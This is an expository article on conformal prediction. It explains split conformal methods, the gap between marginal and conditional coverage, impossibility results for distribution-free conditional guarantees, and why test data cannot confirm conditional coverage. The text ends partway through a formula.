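# Conditional coverage in conformal prediction: why data cannot confirm it and what is measured instead

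## Conformal prediction and the two kinds of coverage

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single best guess with a set of candidate answers, constructed to contain the true answer with a probability the user chooses beforehand. For example, it might return a short list of animals instead of the label "fox squirrel", or a range instead of a forecast that blood pressure will fall by 12 mmHg. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered the idea in the 1990s. Interest has grown steeply over roughly the last decade, largely because the method assumes very little about the data and works with any model, including neural networks that are hard to analyze directly.

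The *prediction set* C(x) is the set of candidate answers for an input x, usually an interval when the answer is a number. *Coverage* is the probability that this set contains the true answer. The *target level*, 1−α, is the coverage the user asks for, which is 90% (α = 0.1) below unless stated otherwise. Coverage can be averaged over all the inputs a model will receive or refer to a single input, and the two can differ a great deal.

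### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version of conformal prediction is split conformal prediction, which Vovk and others also call inductive conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the method in a few short steps. It requires two separate sets of data with known answers, one for fitting the model and another, called the calibration data, that is held out from fitting.

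1. Fit a model on the first batch, by any procedure.
2. Choose a *score* s(x, y), a number that is large when the candidate answer y fits the input x badly according to the model.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration cases.
4. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number.
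5. For a new input x, keep every candidate answer whose score is at most q̂. In symbols, C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}.

With 500 calibration cases and a target of 90%, (n+1)(1−α) is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which is rounded up, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. With only eight cases, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. It is then set to infinity by convention, and the prediction set contains every possible answer. An informative prediction set at 90% therefore requires at least nine calibration cases.

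In classification, a common score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label. If the threshold is 0.7, the prediction set contains every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. In regression, the simplest score is the absolute error |y − f̂(x)|, where f̂(x) is the model's prediction, and the set is the interval f̂(x) ± q̂. Its width is the same for every input, however noisy the data are near that input. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local noise gives intervals whose width varies with that estimate.

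The calibration batch is kept separate because a model usually fits its own training cases better than new ones. Scores from the training batch would be too low, and so would the threshold. Full conformal prediction, the older and more general version, avoids splitting the data. It adds the new input to the training data with a candidate answer, refits the model, and repeats this for every candidate answer. This makes better use of the data but takes far more computation.

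### Why the average guarantee holds

The argument needs one assumption about the data, *exchangeability*. A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent because each draw changes what remains. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a small example that is neither: two binary variables that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, although knowing one helps predict the other. The assumption excludes data whose order carries information, such as data from a clinic whose patients have grown older since it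 collected its calibration cases.

Suppose the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new case's true answer, which can't be computed yet because the answer is unknown. By step 5, the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂. The model and the score function were fixed before the calibration data came in, so all n+1 scores come from applying the same function to exchangeable cases. The scores are therefore exchangeable too.

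If no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1 among the n+1 scores. It falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n+1). Since k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, where the +1 counts the new case, this probability is at least 1−α. With 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, k is 451 and the probability is 451/501, or 90.02%. Using the 450th score, because 450 is 90% of 500, would give 450/501, or 89.8%, just short of the target.

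Without ties among the scores, coverage is also at most 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the method overcovers only slightly. With ties, the lower bound still holds, but coverage can exceed the upper bound, which happens easily when scores take only a few values.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, show that constructing the prediction set is equivalent to running a permutation test on each candidate answer y. The test's hypothesis is that the n calibration cases and the new case, with y as its answer, form an exchangeable sequence. The test computes the share of the n+1 scores, including y's own, that are at least as large as y's, and rejects the hypothesis if that share is at most α. The prediction set contains every y for which the test does not reject.

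The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. It holds even if the scores are random noise, in which case the sets would be random samples of labels, large enough to contain the true label 90% of the time but useless. As Angelopoulos and Bates stress, the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

What the rank argument establishes is *marginal coverage*:

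P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) ) ≥ 1−α.

Here Xₙ₊₁ is the new input and Yₙ₊₁ its true answer. The probability runs over everything random, as Tibshirani and colleagues note: the calibration cases, the new input and the new answer. *Conditional coverage* fixes the input and asks for the same level there:

P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ = x ) ≥ 1−α for almost every x.

"Almost every" means that the inputs at which the inequality fails have probability zero taken together.

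*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard illustration. A doctor tells each new patient how much their blood pressure can be expected to fall, given their age, family history and symptoms, as a range such as 10 to 15 mmHg. The target level is 95%. Under marginal coverage, the doctor's statements are right for 95% of all the patients the doctor might see. They could still be right for 0% of patients under 25, if coverage above 95% among older patients makes up for it. Conditional coverage rules this out by requiring the range stated for each patient to have a 95% chance of being right for patients with exactly the same characteristics.

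Suppose a group makes up a share w of all inputs, and prediction sets miss the true answer in at most a fraction α of all cases. Even if every miss falls in that group, its miss rate is at most α/w, so its coverage is at least 1 − α/w. Marginal coverage alone guarantees nothing higher. For the doctor, the sets can miss for every patient under 25 only if those patients are no more than 5% of the total. For a group that is half the population, coverage can still be as low as 90%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a predictor with a nominal error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both could be unhappy with calling 5% the probability of error. With equal numbers of men and women, 10% is the highest error rate possible for either group under the bound.

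For a prediction rule that is fixed after calibration, let the *coverage indicator* Z equal 1 if the prediction set contains the true answer for a test case and 0 otherwise. The *local coverage* is p(x) = P(Z = 1 | X = x), in the notation of *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025). Marginal coverage is the mean of p(X) over all inputs, while conditional coverage concerns each value of p(x) separately. A rule with p(x) = 0.9 everywhere and a rule with p(x) = 1 on nine tenths of the inputs and 0 on the rest both have marginal coverage 0.9.

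Barber and colleagues' definition requires local coverage of at least 1−α, while Braun and colleagues' requires it to equal 1−α. Under the second definition, *overcoverage*, which is local coverage above the target, counts as a departure just as *undercoverage* does. This difference matters because sets that cover too often are usually larger than they need to be.

The textbook prediction interval from ordinary least squares has conditional coverage at every x if the answers follow a linear model with normal errors of constant variance. Conformal prediction avoids assumptions of this kind. Without them, no method can guarantee conditional coverage at almost every input and still return useful sets, at least when inputs vary continuously.

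### Conditioning on the input or on the calibration data

The word "conditional" has more than one use in this literature. Vovk distinguishes conditioning on the training set (which for him includes the calibration data), on the new input, and on the new case's true label. Conditioning on the label gives a separate error rate for each true label, much like false positive and false negative rates. The first two are easy to confuse, and Barber and colleagues distinguish them in a footnote.

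Conditioning on the calibration data means asking about the particular threshold one has:

P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | calibration data ).

Suppose a hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for years. If its calibration sample happens to include too many well-predicted patients, the threshold will be too low, and coverage averaged over all later patients may settle at 88%. This is consistent with the marginal guarantee, which averages over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. With a larger calibration sample, this coverage tends to be closer to the target or above it. Vovk proved that unmodified split conformal prediction controls this kind of error with high probability when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

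Coverage conditional on the input can fail however large and typical the calibration sample is. In the doctor's case, the threshold can be exactly right for the population and still miss the youngest patients every time. More calibration data only makes the estimate of that threshold more precise. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) states that coverage is achievable conditional on the sample but impossible conditional on the input.

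The formula for conditional coverage above fixes the input but leaves the calibration data random. The local coverage p(x) fixes both, because it describes one finished rule at one input. A user has one finished rule, so p(x) is the quantity that matters in practice.

### Three prediction methods on one problem

A small classification problem with five labels illustrates these differences. Half of all inputs are easy, meaning that one label is certain. The other half are hard, and the five labels have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. The most likely label may change from input to input, and the inputs may differ in any other way. Suppose the model has learned all these probabilities exactly, so that none of the results below are due to model error.

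**Method A** uses the score from above, one minus the probability of the label, with one threshold for all inputs. The true label of an easy input always scores 0. The true label of a hard input scores 0.5 with probability 0.5, 0.7 with probability 0.3, and 0.9 or more otherwise. Across the whole population, 50% of true labels score 0, 25% score 0.5 and 15% score 0.7, which adds up to 90%. The threshold is therefore 0.7, and the method keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. Easy inputs get one label and hard inputs get two. Coverage is 100% on the easy half and 0.5 + 0.3 = 80% on the hard half.

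**Method B** uses the same score but calibrates each half separately. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage under this procedure reaches the target within every group. On the easy half, a threshold of 0 is enough. On the hard half, two labels cover only 80%, so the threshold rises to 0.9 and the third label is included, bringing coverage to exactly 90%.

**Method C** always returns the two most likely labels. It also fits the conformal recipe, using a label's rank in the model's ordering as the score. The top label is correct for 75% of all inputs, and one of the top two is correct for 90%. For an easy input, the other four labels all have probability zero, so the method adds any one of them to the top label.

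| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set size, easy inputs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Set size, hard inputs | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage, easy inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage, hard inputs | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Marginal coverage | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Average set size | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

The example treats all three rules as fixed and takes their thresholds from the population, so there is no sampling error. With sampling, Method A's threshold would vary. Exactly 90% of its true labels score 0.7 or less, so even a large calibration sample would give a threshold of 0.7 only about half of the time and 0.9 otherwise.

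All three methods meet the marginal target of 90%, but only Method B reaches 90% at every input. It does so because it is given the right two groups in this example, and because all inputs within a group have the same label probabilities, apart from which label has which probability. Method B still falls short of the stricter definition, which requires exactly 90%, because it covers easy inputs 100% of the time. Lowering that to 90% would not be sensible, since it would mean deliberately leaving the certain label out of the set one time in ten.

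Methods A and C have 80% coverage on hard inputs, the lowest that 90% marginal coverage permits for half the population (1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8). Method A is also a realistic case. Angelopoulos and Bates write that its score yields the smallest sets on average but tends to undercover hard subgroups and overcover easy ones.

### Why the difference matters to a user

People who use these sets often take the stated percentage to be about the case in front of them. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, lists this first among the misreadings she meets in medical papers. Her example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that starts by observing that every patient is unique and presents conformal prediction as a tool that "can produce personalized measures of uncertainty". The mistake is understandable, because the prediction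 set is computed from the patient's own data and changes from patient to patient. But the 90% is the rate at which the sets contain the true answer over the whole stream of patients.

Whether that is good enough depends on the decision. A hospital that runs Method A on every patient and plans for one missed diagnosis in ten is planning for the right number. A doctor who rules out the three diagnoses missing from the set in a hard case will be wrong one time in five while expecting to be wrong one time in ten. Doctors are also most likely to consult the set in hard cases, because in easy ones the model's single best guess would do just as well.

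## Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

To serve these doctors, a method would have to reach the target level for every patient, whatever the population looks like. The guarantee of marginal coverage is *distribution-free*, meaning that it holds for every possible distribution of the data, without assumptions such as smoothness. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved that when inputs vary continuously, any method with a distribution-free guarantee of conditional coverage must return useless prediction sets. Vovk proved a version of their result that covers both numerical answers and labels.

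### The theorem

The theorem concerns *nonatomic* inputs, for which no single value has positive probability, so that no exact value is expected to repeat. Photographs and detailed patient records are nonatomic for practical purposes. Suppose a method learns from n labelled cases and has conditional coverage at level 1−α for every distribution. Then, for any distribution and almost any input x whose exact value has probability zero:

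- if the answer is a number, the prediction set at x has infinite length with probability at least 1−α;
- if the answer is one of K labels, the prediction set at x contains each label with probability at least 1−α, so its expected size is at least (1−α)K.

Both probabilities are taken over the labelled cases. In the five-label problem, a method with this guarantee would return 4.5 labels on average for almost every input, including the easy ones.

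The bound applies to every distribution with nonatomic inputs, however well behaved. The theorem therefore also rules out a method that guarantees conditional coverage while returning small sets on well-behaved data and large ones only on erratic data.

Method B's conditional coverage depends on all hard inputs having the same label probabilities, so it is not a counterexample. Suppose instead that for half of the hard inputs all five labels were equally likely. Calibrating on the hard inputs would then give a threshold of 0.8. Method B would return all five labels for the new kind of input and two for the old kind, and coverage on the old kind would drop back to 80%. A rule can therefore have conditional coverage on one population without any guarantee for others.

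### The proof

Tibshirani and colleagues give a short proof that changes the distribution of the answer at only one input. The proof for K labels is as follows.

1. Take any distribution P and an input x₀ whose exact value has probability zero, although inputs close to it do occur.
2. Define a second distribution, P̃, that agrees with P everywhere except at x₀. There, P̃ makes all K labels equally likely.
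3. Draw n labelled cases. The probability that one of them has the input x₀ is zero, so samples from P and P̃ have the same distribution. The prediction set at x₀ depends on the sample, so it too has the same distribution under both.
4. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including P̃. Under P̃, the set at x₀ must therefore contain a label picked uniformly at random with probability at least 1−α.
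5. A set of m labels contains such a label with probability m/K. Averaged over samples, this is the expected set size divided by K, so the expected size at x₀ is at least (1−α)K.
6. By step 3, the expected size is the same under P.

Tibshirani and colleagues state the argument using hypothesis tests. A prediction set contains the answers a test does not reject, so small sets require a test that rejects often. But a test with a false alarm rate of α cannot reject more often than α when the data look just as they would under the hypothesis. The general form of this bound comes from a 1955 paper by Kraft, who credited it to Le Cam.

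For numerical answers, there is no uniform distribution over the whole number line, so the proof makes all values in a window of length A equally likely at x₀. The same steps show that the set covers at least a share 1−α of the window on average. For a 90% target and a window 1,000 mmHg long, the expected length is at least 900 mmHg. Because the window can be arbitrarily long, the expected length is infinite. If the answer must lie in a known range, the expected length is at least 90% of that range.

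This proof uses a slightly weaker requirement than the definition of conditional coverage given earlier. Tibshirani and colleagues require coverage at every input in the support of the distribution, whereas "almost every x" permits failure at a single point of probability zero, such as x₀. A variation on the proof handles such points. Suppose each case comes from P with probability 1−ε and is (x₀, y) with probability ε, where ε is tiny. Under this mixture, x₀ has positive probability and its label is always y, so the set at x₀ must contain y with probability at least 1−α. A sample of n cases includes the added case with probability at most nε, which is 0.05% for 500 cases and an ε of one in a million. Otherwise it is an ordinary sample from P. Under P, the set at x₀ must therefore contain y with probability at least 1−α−nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the probability is at least 1−α,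 and the same holds for every other label.

The proof does not work when an exact input has positive probability, because changing the answers at that input changes the sample. Vovk points out that a method can then ignore all cases with other inputs and still return narrow sets, given enough cases with this one. That takes a lot of data even for simple records. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 distinct inputs, and a 90% target needs at least nine calibration cases for each, or at least 9,216 in total. The proof also does not work if we assume a linear model, as the least-squares interval does. Changing the answers at x₀ alone then gives a distribution P̃ outside the model, so the guarantee need not hold for it.

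### A rule with perfect coverage and no information

A trivial rule attains the bound for labels. For each new input, it returns the set of all possible answers with probability 1−α and the empty set otherwise, without using the input or any data. When the answers are numbers, the full set is the whole number line.

This rule has conditional coverage of exactly 1−α at every input and for every distribution. Unlike Method B, it satisfies even the strict definition that Braun and colleagues use. In the five-label problem, its average set size is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, the minimum in the theorem. Tibshirani and colleagues use it as the benchmark: at a nonatomic input, no method with a distribution-free conditional guarantee has a smaller expected set size.

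The trivial rule would also pass any test of coverage, whether over the whole population, within groups or at single inputs. Judged by coverage alone, it beats Method A, which covers only 80% of hard inputs but returns 1.5 labels on average. Coverage therefore needs to be reported with a measure of set size.

### Coverage in every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker requirement would help. They choose a minimum share δ of the population and require

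P( Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁) | Xₙ₊₁ ∈ G ) ≥ 1−α

for every distribution and every group of inputs G with probability at least δ. With δ = 1 this is marginal coverage, and requiring it for all δ > 0 gives back conditional coverage. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, coverage must be at least 95% in every group that makes up a tenth of the patients or more. The groups need no medical meaning. Patients whose weight in grams ends in 7 count as one.

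An easy way to meet this requirement is to ask for marginal coverage at the higher level 1−αδ. In the worst case, as with the patients under 25, every miss falls in G. The miss rate in G is then at most αδ divided by the probability of G. Since that probability is at least δ, the miss rate is at most α.

For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, αδ is 0.005, so the method must produce 99.5% intervals to guarantee 95% coverage. The table shows the effect for several values of δ. Its last column assumes normal errors with the same standard deviation everywhere and a model that predicts the mean correctly.

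| Smallest group protected at 95% | Marginal level needed | Fewest calibration cases for a finite interval | Half-width in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 95% | 19 | 1.96 |
| 50% | 97.5% | 39 | 2.24 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 199 | 2.81 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 1,999 | 3.48 |

In the five-label problem, guaranteeing 90% coverage for every group that makes up half of the population requires marginal coverage of 95%. That raises Method A's threshold to 0.9. Its sets are then the same size as Method B's, with one label for easy inputs and three for hard ones, even though nobody has specified which inputs are hard. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every group that makes up 10% of the population requires marginal coverage of 99%, and Method A then returns all five labels for every hard input.

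Raising the marginal level makes no use of what distinguishes one group from another, so it looks wasteful. Barber and colleagues proved that nothing does essentially better. Let L(t) be the shortest average length of any intervals with marginal coverage t, chosen by someone who knows the distribution. For nonatomic inputs, every method that meets the requirement has an expected length of at least

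min over c between 0 and 1 of (1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαδ).

Each value of c corresponds to a simple method that runs another method with marginal coverage 1−cαδ, keeps the resulting set with probability (1−α)/(1−cα), and otherwise returns the empty set. Setting c = 1 gives the easy solution above, and c = 0 gives the trivial rule. With the normal errors of the table and δ = 0.1, the minimum is at c = 1, so no method can have an average length below 5.61 standard deviations, compared with 3.92 for ordinary 95% intervals. Split conformal prediction at the 99.5% level comes close to this minimum if its model learns the mean well.

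The reason is a lemma by Barber and colleagues. A method with the required coverage in every group of inputs of probability δ must also have that coverage in every group of complete cases (pairs of an input and its answer) of probability δ. Such a group can consist of exactly the cases with unusual answers. A fixed rule that misses 5% of all cases has only 50% coverage in a group that contains all those misses and makes up 10% of cases. To reach 95% coverage in that group, the rule may miss at most 5% of the group, or 0.5% of all cases, so it again needs 99.5% coverage overall.

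The proof of the lemma uses a pool of a billion cases drawn from P. A sample of 500 cases drawn from this pool with replacement is almost indistinguishable from a sample drawn directly from P, because the chance of drawing any case twice is below 0.03%. Each input occurs only once in the pool, so any selection of complete cases is also a selection of inputs. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including the pool, so it applies to that selection. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes this kind of group coverage as a trivial corollary of unconditional prediction.

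### Guarantees for a restricted class of groups

These results depend on requiring coverage for every conceivable group. A patient is more likely to care about coverage among similar patients, and useful guarantees are possible for a limited list of groups. The simplest approach is to divide the inputs into fixed, separate groups and give each its own threshold, as in Method B. The general technique is called Mondrian conformal prediction.

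For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group and give a new input the largest threshold among the groups that contain it. How useful the intervals are depends on how rich the list of groups is, which they measure by its *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of points such that, for every subset, some group contains the points in that subset and none of the others. The collection of all balls in d-dimensional space has VC dimension d+1. If the VC dimension is small relative to δn/log²(n), the intervals are close to the best of their form.

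If the list of groups is too rich, the earlier lower bound applies again. When the list includes all balls and the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data, this happens once the dimension d is at least 2n+1, where n is the number of labelled examples. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so with 1,535 or fewer labelled images, the bound applies even if each group contains only images similar to a given one. Computing the largest threshold over so many groups may also be infeasible, and Barber and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

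Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès replaced groups with weights. Their starting point is that local coverage equals 1−α at almost every input exactly when

E[ w(X) (Z − (1−α)) ] = 0

for every bounded weight function w, where Z is the coverage indicator. A weight of 1 everywhere gives marginal coverage, and a weight of 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage in that group. Requiring the equation for all weights is impossible in any useful way, so they require it only for weighted sums of d chosen features, such as age and membership of certain groups. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this condition among the partial ways around the impossibility result.

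The method replaces the single threshold q̂ with a threshold h(x) that is a weighted sum of the d features. It fits h to the scores by quantile regression, which for a 90% target applies a penalty of 0.9 for each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls below. At the best fit, the rate of change of the average penalty is zero in every direction w in the class. That rate is the average of w(X)(Z − 0.9), so the best fit satisfies the equation for every weight in the class. With two features that mark the easy and the hard half, this reproduces Method B.

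Gibbs, Cherian and Candès include the new case in the fit, with each possible value of its score. A randomized version then covers exactly 1−α in every listed group, even if the groups overlap, but each new input requires solving an optimization problem. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction*, fits h only once, on the calibration data. With high probability over the calibration sample, the miss rate in every listed group G exceeds α by at most a constant times

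√( α d log n / (n P(G)) ) + d log n / (n P(G)),

leaving out a small term for the confidence level. Here d is the number of groups and nP(G) is the expected number of calibration cases in G. For ten groups of 10% each, a 90% target and 100,000 calibration cases, the expression comes to about 4.5 percentage points if the constant is 1. Duchi does not specify the constant, so this only indicates the order of magnitude. Apart from logarithmic factors, Duchi shows that no method based on thresholds of this kind can have a better worst-case rate.

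### Limiting how often coverage is low

One can also limit the share of inputs with low coverage, without listing groups. Marginal coverage limits the mean of the local miss rate, 1 − p(x), to α, and conditional coverage limits its maximum to α. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, study the requirements in between, which limit the mean of the miss rate's k-th power to αᵏ.

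By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs with a miss rate of ε or more is then at most (α/ε)ᵏ. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, marginal coverage (k = 1) allows half of all inputs to have coverage of 80% or less, as Method A does. With k = 2, the limit is a quarter. Method A's mean squared miss rate is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, twice the permitted 0.01, so it fails the k = 2 requirement. Method B's is 0.005, so it passes.

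For single inputs, this is hard to guarantee beyond k = 1, because the data usually contain only one answer for each input. Estimating the square of a miss rate takes two independent answers at the same input, since both are misses with probability (1 − p(x))². Lee and Ren therefore replace single inputs with neighborhoods. They divide the calibration cases into pairs, draw a random neighborhood for each pair, and keep the pairs whose inputs both fall inside their neighborhood. They then choose the smallest threshold for which both answers are misses in at most a fraction α² of these pairs, after a small correction.

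The result is an exact distribution-free guarantee on the average miss rate in a random neighborhood, so coverage can still be uneven within a neighborhood. Small neighborhoods also need a lot of data. If all neighborhoods are the same size, the correction amounts to counting one extra double miss, so a 90% target needs at least 100 usable pairs before any finite threshold qualifies. A neighborhood with 10% of the inputs contains both members of a pair only 1% of the time, so getting 100 usable pairs takes about 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 calibration cases.

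### Smoothness and growing samples

Average coverage over a neighborhood is a much better guide to coverage at a single input if the distribution of the answer changes only gradually from one input to the next. Such an assumption rules out the isolated change at x₀ that the impossibility proof depends on. Lei and Wasserman used it to obtain conditional coverage in the limit. They divide the inputs into small bins and guarantee coverage within each, a property they call local validity. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) explains that local validity can be achieved with a finite sample and without assumptions, and that under mild regularity conditions it implies conditional coverage as the sample grows. The bins shrink while the number of cases in each increases, until coverage in a bin nearly equals coverage at any input in it.

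The approach becomes impractical as the number of measurements grows. Dividing each of three measurements into ten ranges makes 1,000 bins, which need at least 9,000 calibration cases for a 90% target. Ten measurements make ten billion bins. How small the bins must be depends on how quickly the answers change with the input, and a user who assumes only that the change is gradual does not know how quick it is.

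## Why test data cannot confirm conditional coverage

A method without a conditional guarantee can still produce a rule that has conditional coverage, as Method B does in the five-label problem. A hospital might therefore hope to check its own rule after calibration by computing the coverage indicator Z for fresh test cases and seeing whether the local coverage p(x) is 90% at every x. This seems easier than guaranteeing coverage in advance, because it concerns one finished rule and one patient population.

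Test data can check marginal coverage because Z is always 0 or 1, so its average over 1,000 independent test cases has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, whatever the distribution. For the mean of an unbounded quantity, by contrast, every distribution-free confidence interval has infinite expected length, a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove. A huge value that is too rare to appear in the sample can shift the mean by any amount. Local coverage has a similar problem even though Z is bounded, because variation too fine to show up in the sample can put p(x) anywhere between 0 and 1.

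### One observation per input

When the input distribution is nonatomic, each test input x appears only once, so the sample has only one observation of whether the prediction set at x contains the label. If it does, the local coverage p(x) could be anything above zero, and if it doesn't, p(x) could be anything below one.

Suppose a rule misses the true answer for 10% of patients. Every patient may have a 10% risk of a miss. Or the outcome may depend on a detail in the record that the model overlooks, so that a miss is certain for a tenth of the patients and impossible for the others. A patient's record does not fully determine a future fall in blood pressure, for example, so the coverage probability p(x) can be 0.9. But when each input is a clear photograph of an animal, only one label is correct. A fixed prediction set either contains that label or doesn't, so p(x) is 0 or 1 at every input.

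A single indicator equals 1 with probability 0.9 in both cases, but a second observation at the same input would help to tell them apart. Two indicators for the same input agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 if every patient has a 10% risk, and they always agree if the record determines the outcome.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

In world 1, p(x) = 0.9 at every input. In world 2, the inputs fall into a billion equally likely cells, as they would if a record held nine independent measurements, each with ten equally likely ranges. Before anyone collects data, one random draw per cell decides whether the rule always covers the true answer there (probability 90%) or never does (probability 10%). Each possible set of results across all the cells is one version of world 2. In practically every version, marginal coverage is within 0.01 percentage points of 90%, yet the rule never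 covers the true answer in about 100 million cells.

Now take 1,000 test cases.

1. They form 499,500 pairs, and each pair shares a cell with probability one in a billion. The chance that any two cases share a cell is therefore at most about 0.0005.
2. If no two cases share a cell, each indicator depends on a separate draw. It equals 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the other indicators and of the input, exactly as in world 1.
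3. The two worlds therefore give the same distribution of test data, apart from a discrepancy of at most 0.05%.
4. Let a test be any procedure that takes the 1,000 inputs and indicators and returns "pass" or "fail". If it passes the rule in world 1 with probability 95%, it passes the rule in world 2 with probability at least 94.95%, averaged over the versions.

The averaging in step 4 matters because a tester who guesses a single version beforehand can detect it. The tester would list the cells that version never covers and fail the rule if all 1,000 indicators match the list. In world 1, each indicator matches with probability 0.82 on average, so a complete match practically never happens. But this test is useless against almost all other versions. By Markov's inequality, if a test never fails the rule in world 1, it has a 50% or greater chance of failing the rule for at most 0.1% of the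 versions drawn.

More test data helps only if the number of cells is fixed. Among 180,000 cases, about 16 pairs share one of the billion cells. In world 1, the chance that all 16 pairs agree is about 4%, so a tester who knew the cells could usually tell the worlds apart. But with a trillion cells, the chance that any of the 180,000 cases share a cell is again below 2%. Nonatomic inputs allow any number of cells, so for every sample size there is a version of world 2 with enough cells that test cases are unlikely to share one.

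### What a certificate would be worth

Suppose a regulator wants to certify rules that have conditional coverage, and accepts a 5% risk of certifying a rule that never covers a tenth of the inputs. In the language of hypothesis testing, the null hypothesis is that the rule is in some version of world 2, and rejecting it earns the certificate. The result by Kraft and Le Cam that Tibshirani and colleagues use in their impossibility proof limits what such a test can achieve:

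lowest power over 𝒬 ≤ level + TV( conv(𝒫), conv(𝒬) ).

Here 𝒫 is the set of distributions under the null hypothesis, and 𝒬 is the set of alternatives. The level is the permitted rate of false rejections, and the power is the probability of a correct rejection. The conv of a set is the set of all mixtures of its distributions. TV is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here it is the distance between the closest pair of mixtures, one from 𝒫 and one from 𝒬.

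Someone with the right list could easily distinguish any one version of world 2 from world 1, but the mixture of all versions is within 0.0005 of world 1. With 1,000 test cases, the regulator therefore has at most a 5.05% chance of certifying a rule that has perfect conditional coverage. As the cells become finer, this limit falls to 5%, which the regulator could match by certifying one rule in twenty at random, without using any data.

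A working certificate could also be turned into the kind of guarantee known to be impossible. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a procedure that takes any prediction rule and computes a distribution-free confidence interval for its miss rate at each new input. If the upper end of the interval is low enough, the procedure keeps the prediction set, and otherwise it returns all possible answers. Suppose the intervals are wrong for at most 0.5% of inputs and a set is kept only when the upper end is at most 5%. The new rule then covers at least 90% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. The miss rate in such a group is at most 5% where the intervals are right, and inputs with wrong intervals add at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. If the intervals were usually narrow, the new rule would have this guarantee with small sets, contradicting the lower bound on set size for such groups.

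### The narrowest interval for local coverage

A range for p(x), such as 85% to 95%, would be useful even without a certificate. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, worked out how narrow such a range can be. The theorem applies to the conditional probability of any yes-or-no outcome, so Z can take the place of the outcome. Let I(x) be an interval computed from n test cases, and let a be its permitted error rate. The requirement is

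P( p(X) ∈ I(X) ) ≥ 1−a for every distribution,

where X is a new input. This is a mild requirement, because the interval may be wrong at some inputs as long as it is right often enough on average.

The key lemma is for nonatomic inputs. Let W be a random number between 0 and 1 whose mean at each input x is p(x), drawn without regard to the interval. Then the interval must contain W with probability at least 1−a. The proof extends the two-world argument. Suppose we draw an enormous pool of inputs and set the local coverage at each one to its own draw of W. As with the earlier pool of a billion cases, a test sample from this pool looks like a sample from the original distribution. The interval must therefore contain the local coverage in this new world with probability at least 1−a, and that local coverage is W.

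W can be Z itself. The interval must then contain the outcome, 0 or 1, with probability at least 1−a, but the range from 85% to 95% contains neither value.

The lemma also gives a minimum length for the interval. Suppose local coverage is 0.9 everywhere and the interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Let f(s) be the probability that the interval contains the value s. The expected length of the interval is the integral of f from 0 to 1.

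1. Let W equal 1 with probability 0.8, and otherwise be uniform between 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, as the lemma requires.
2. The lemma then gives 0.8 f(1) + 0.2 ∫f ≥ 0.95.
3. Since f(1) is at most 1, the expected length ∫f is at least (0.95 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.75.

Barber's general formula for constant local coverage uses t, the smaller of p and 1−p. The expected length is at least

- ℓ(t, a) = 1 − a/(2t) if a < t,
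- ℓ(t, a) = t/(2a) if t ≤ a < ½,
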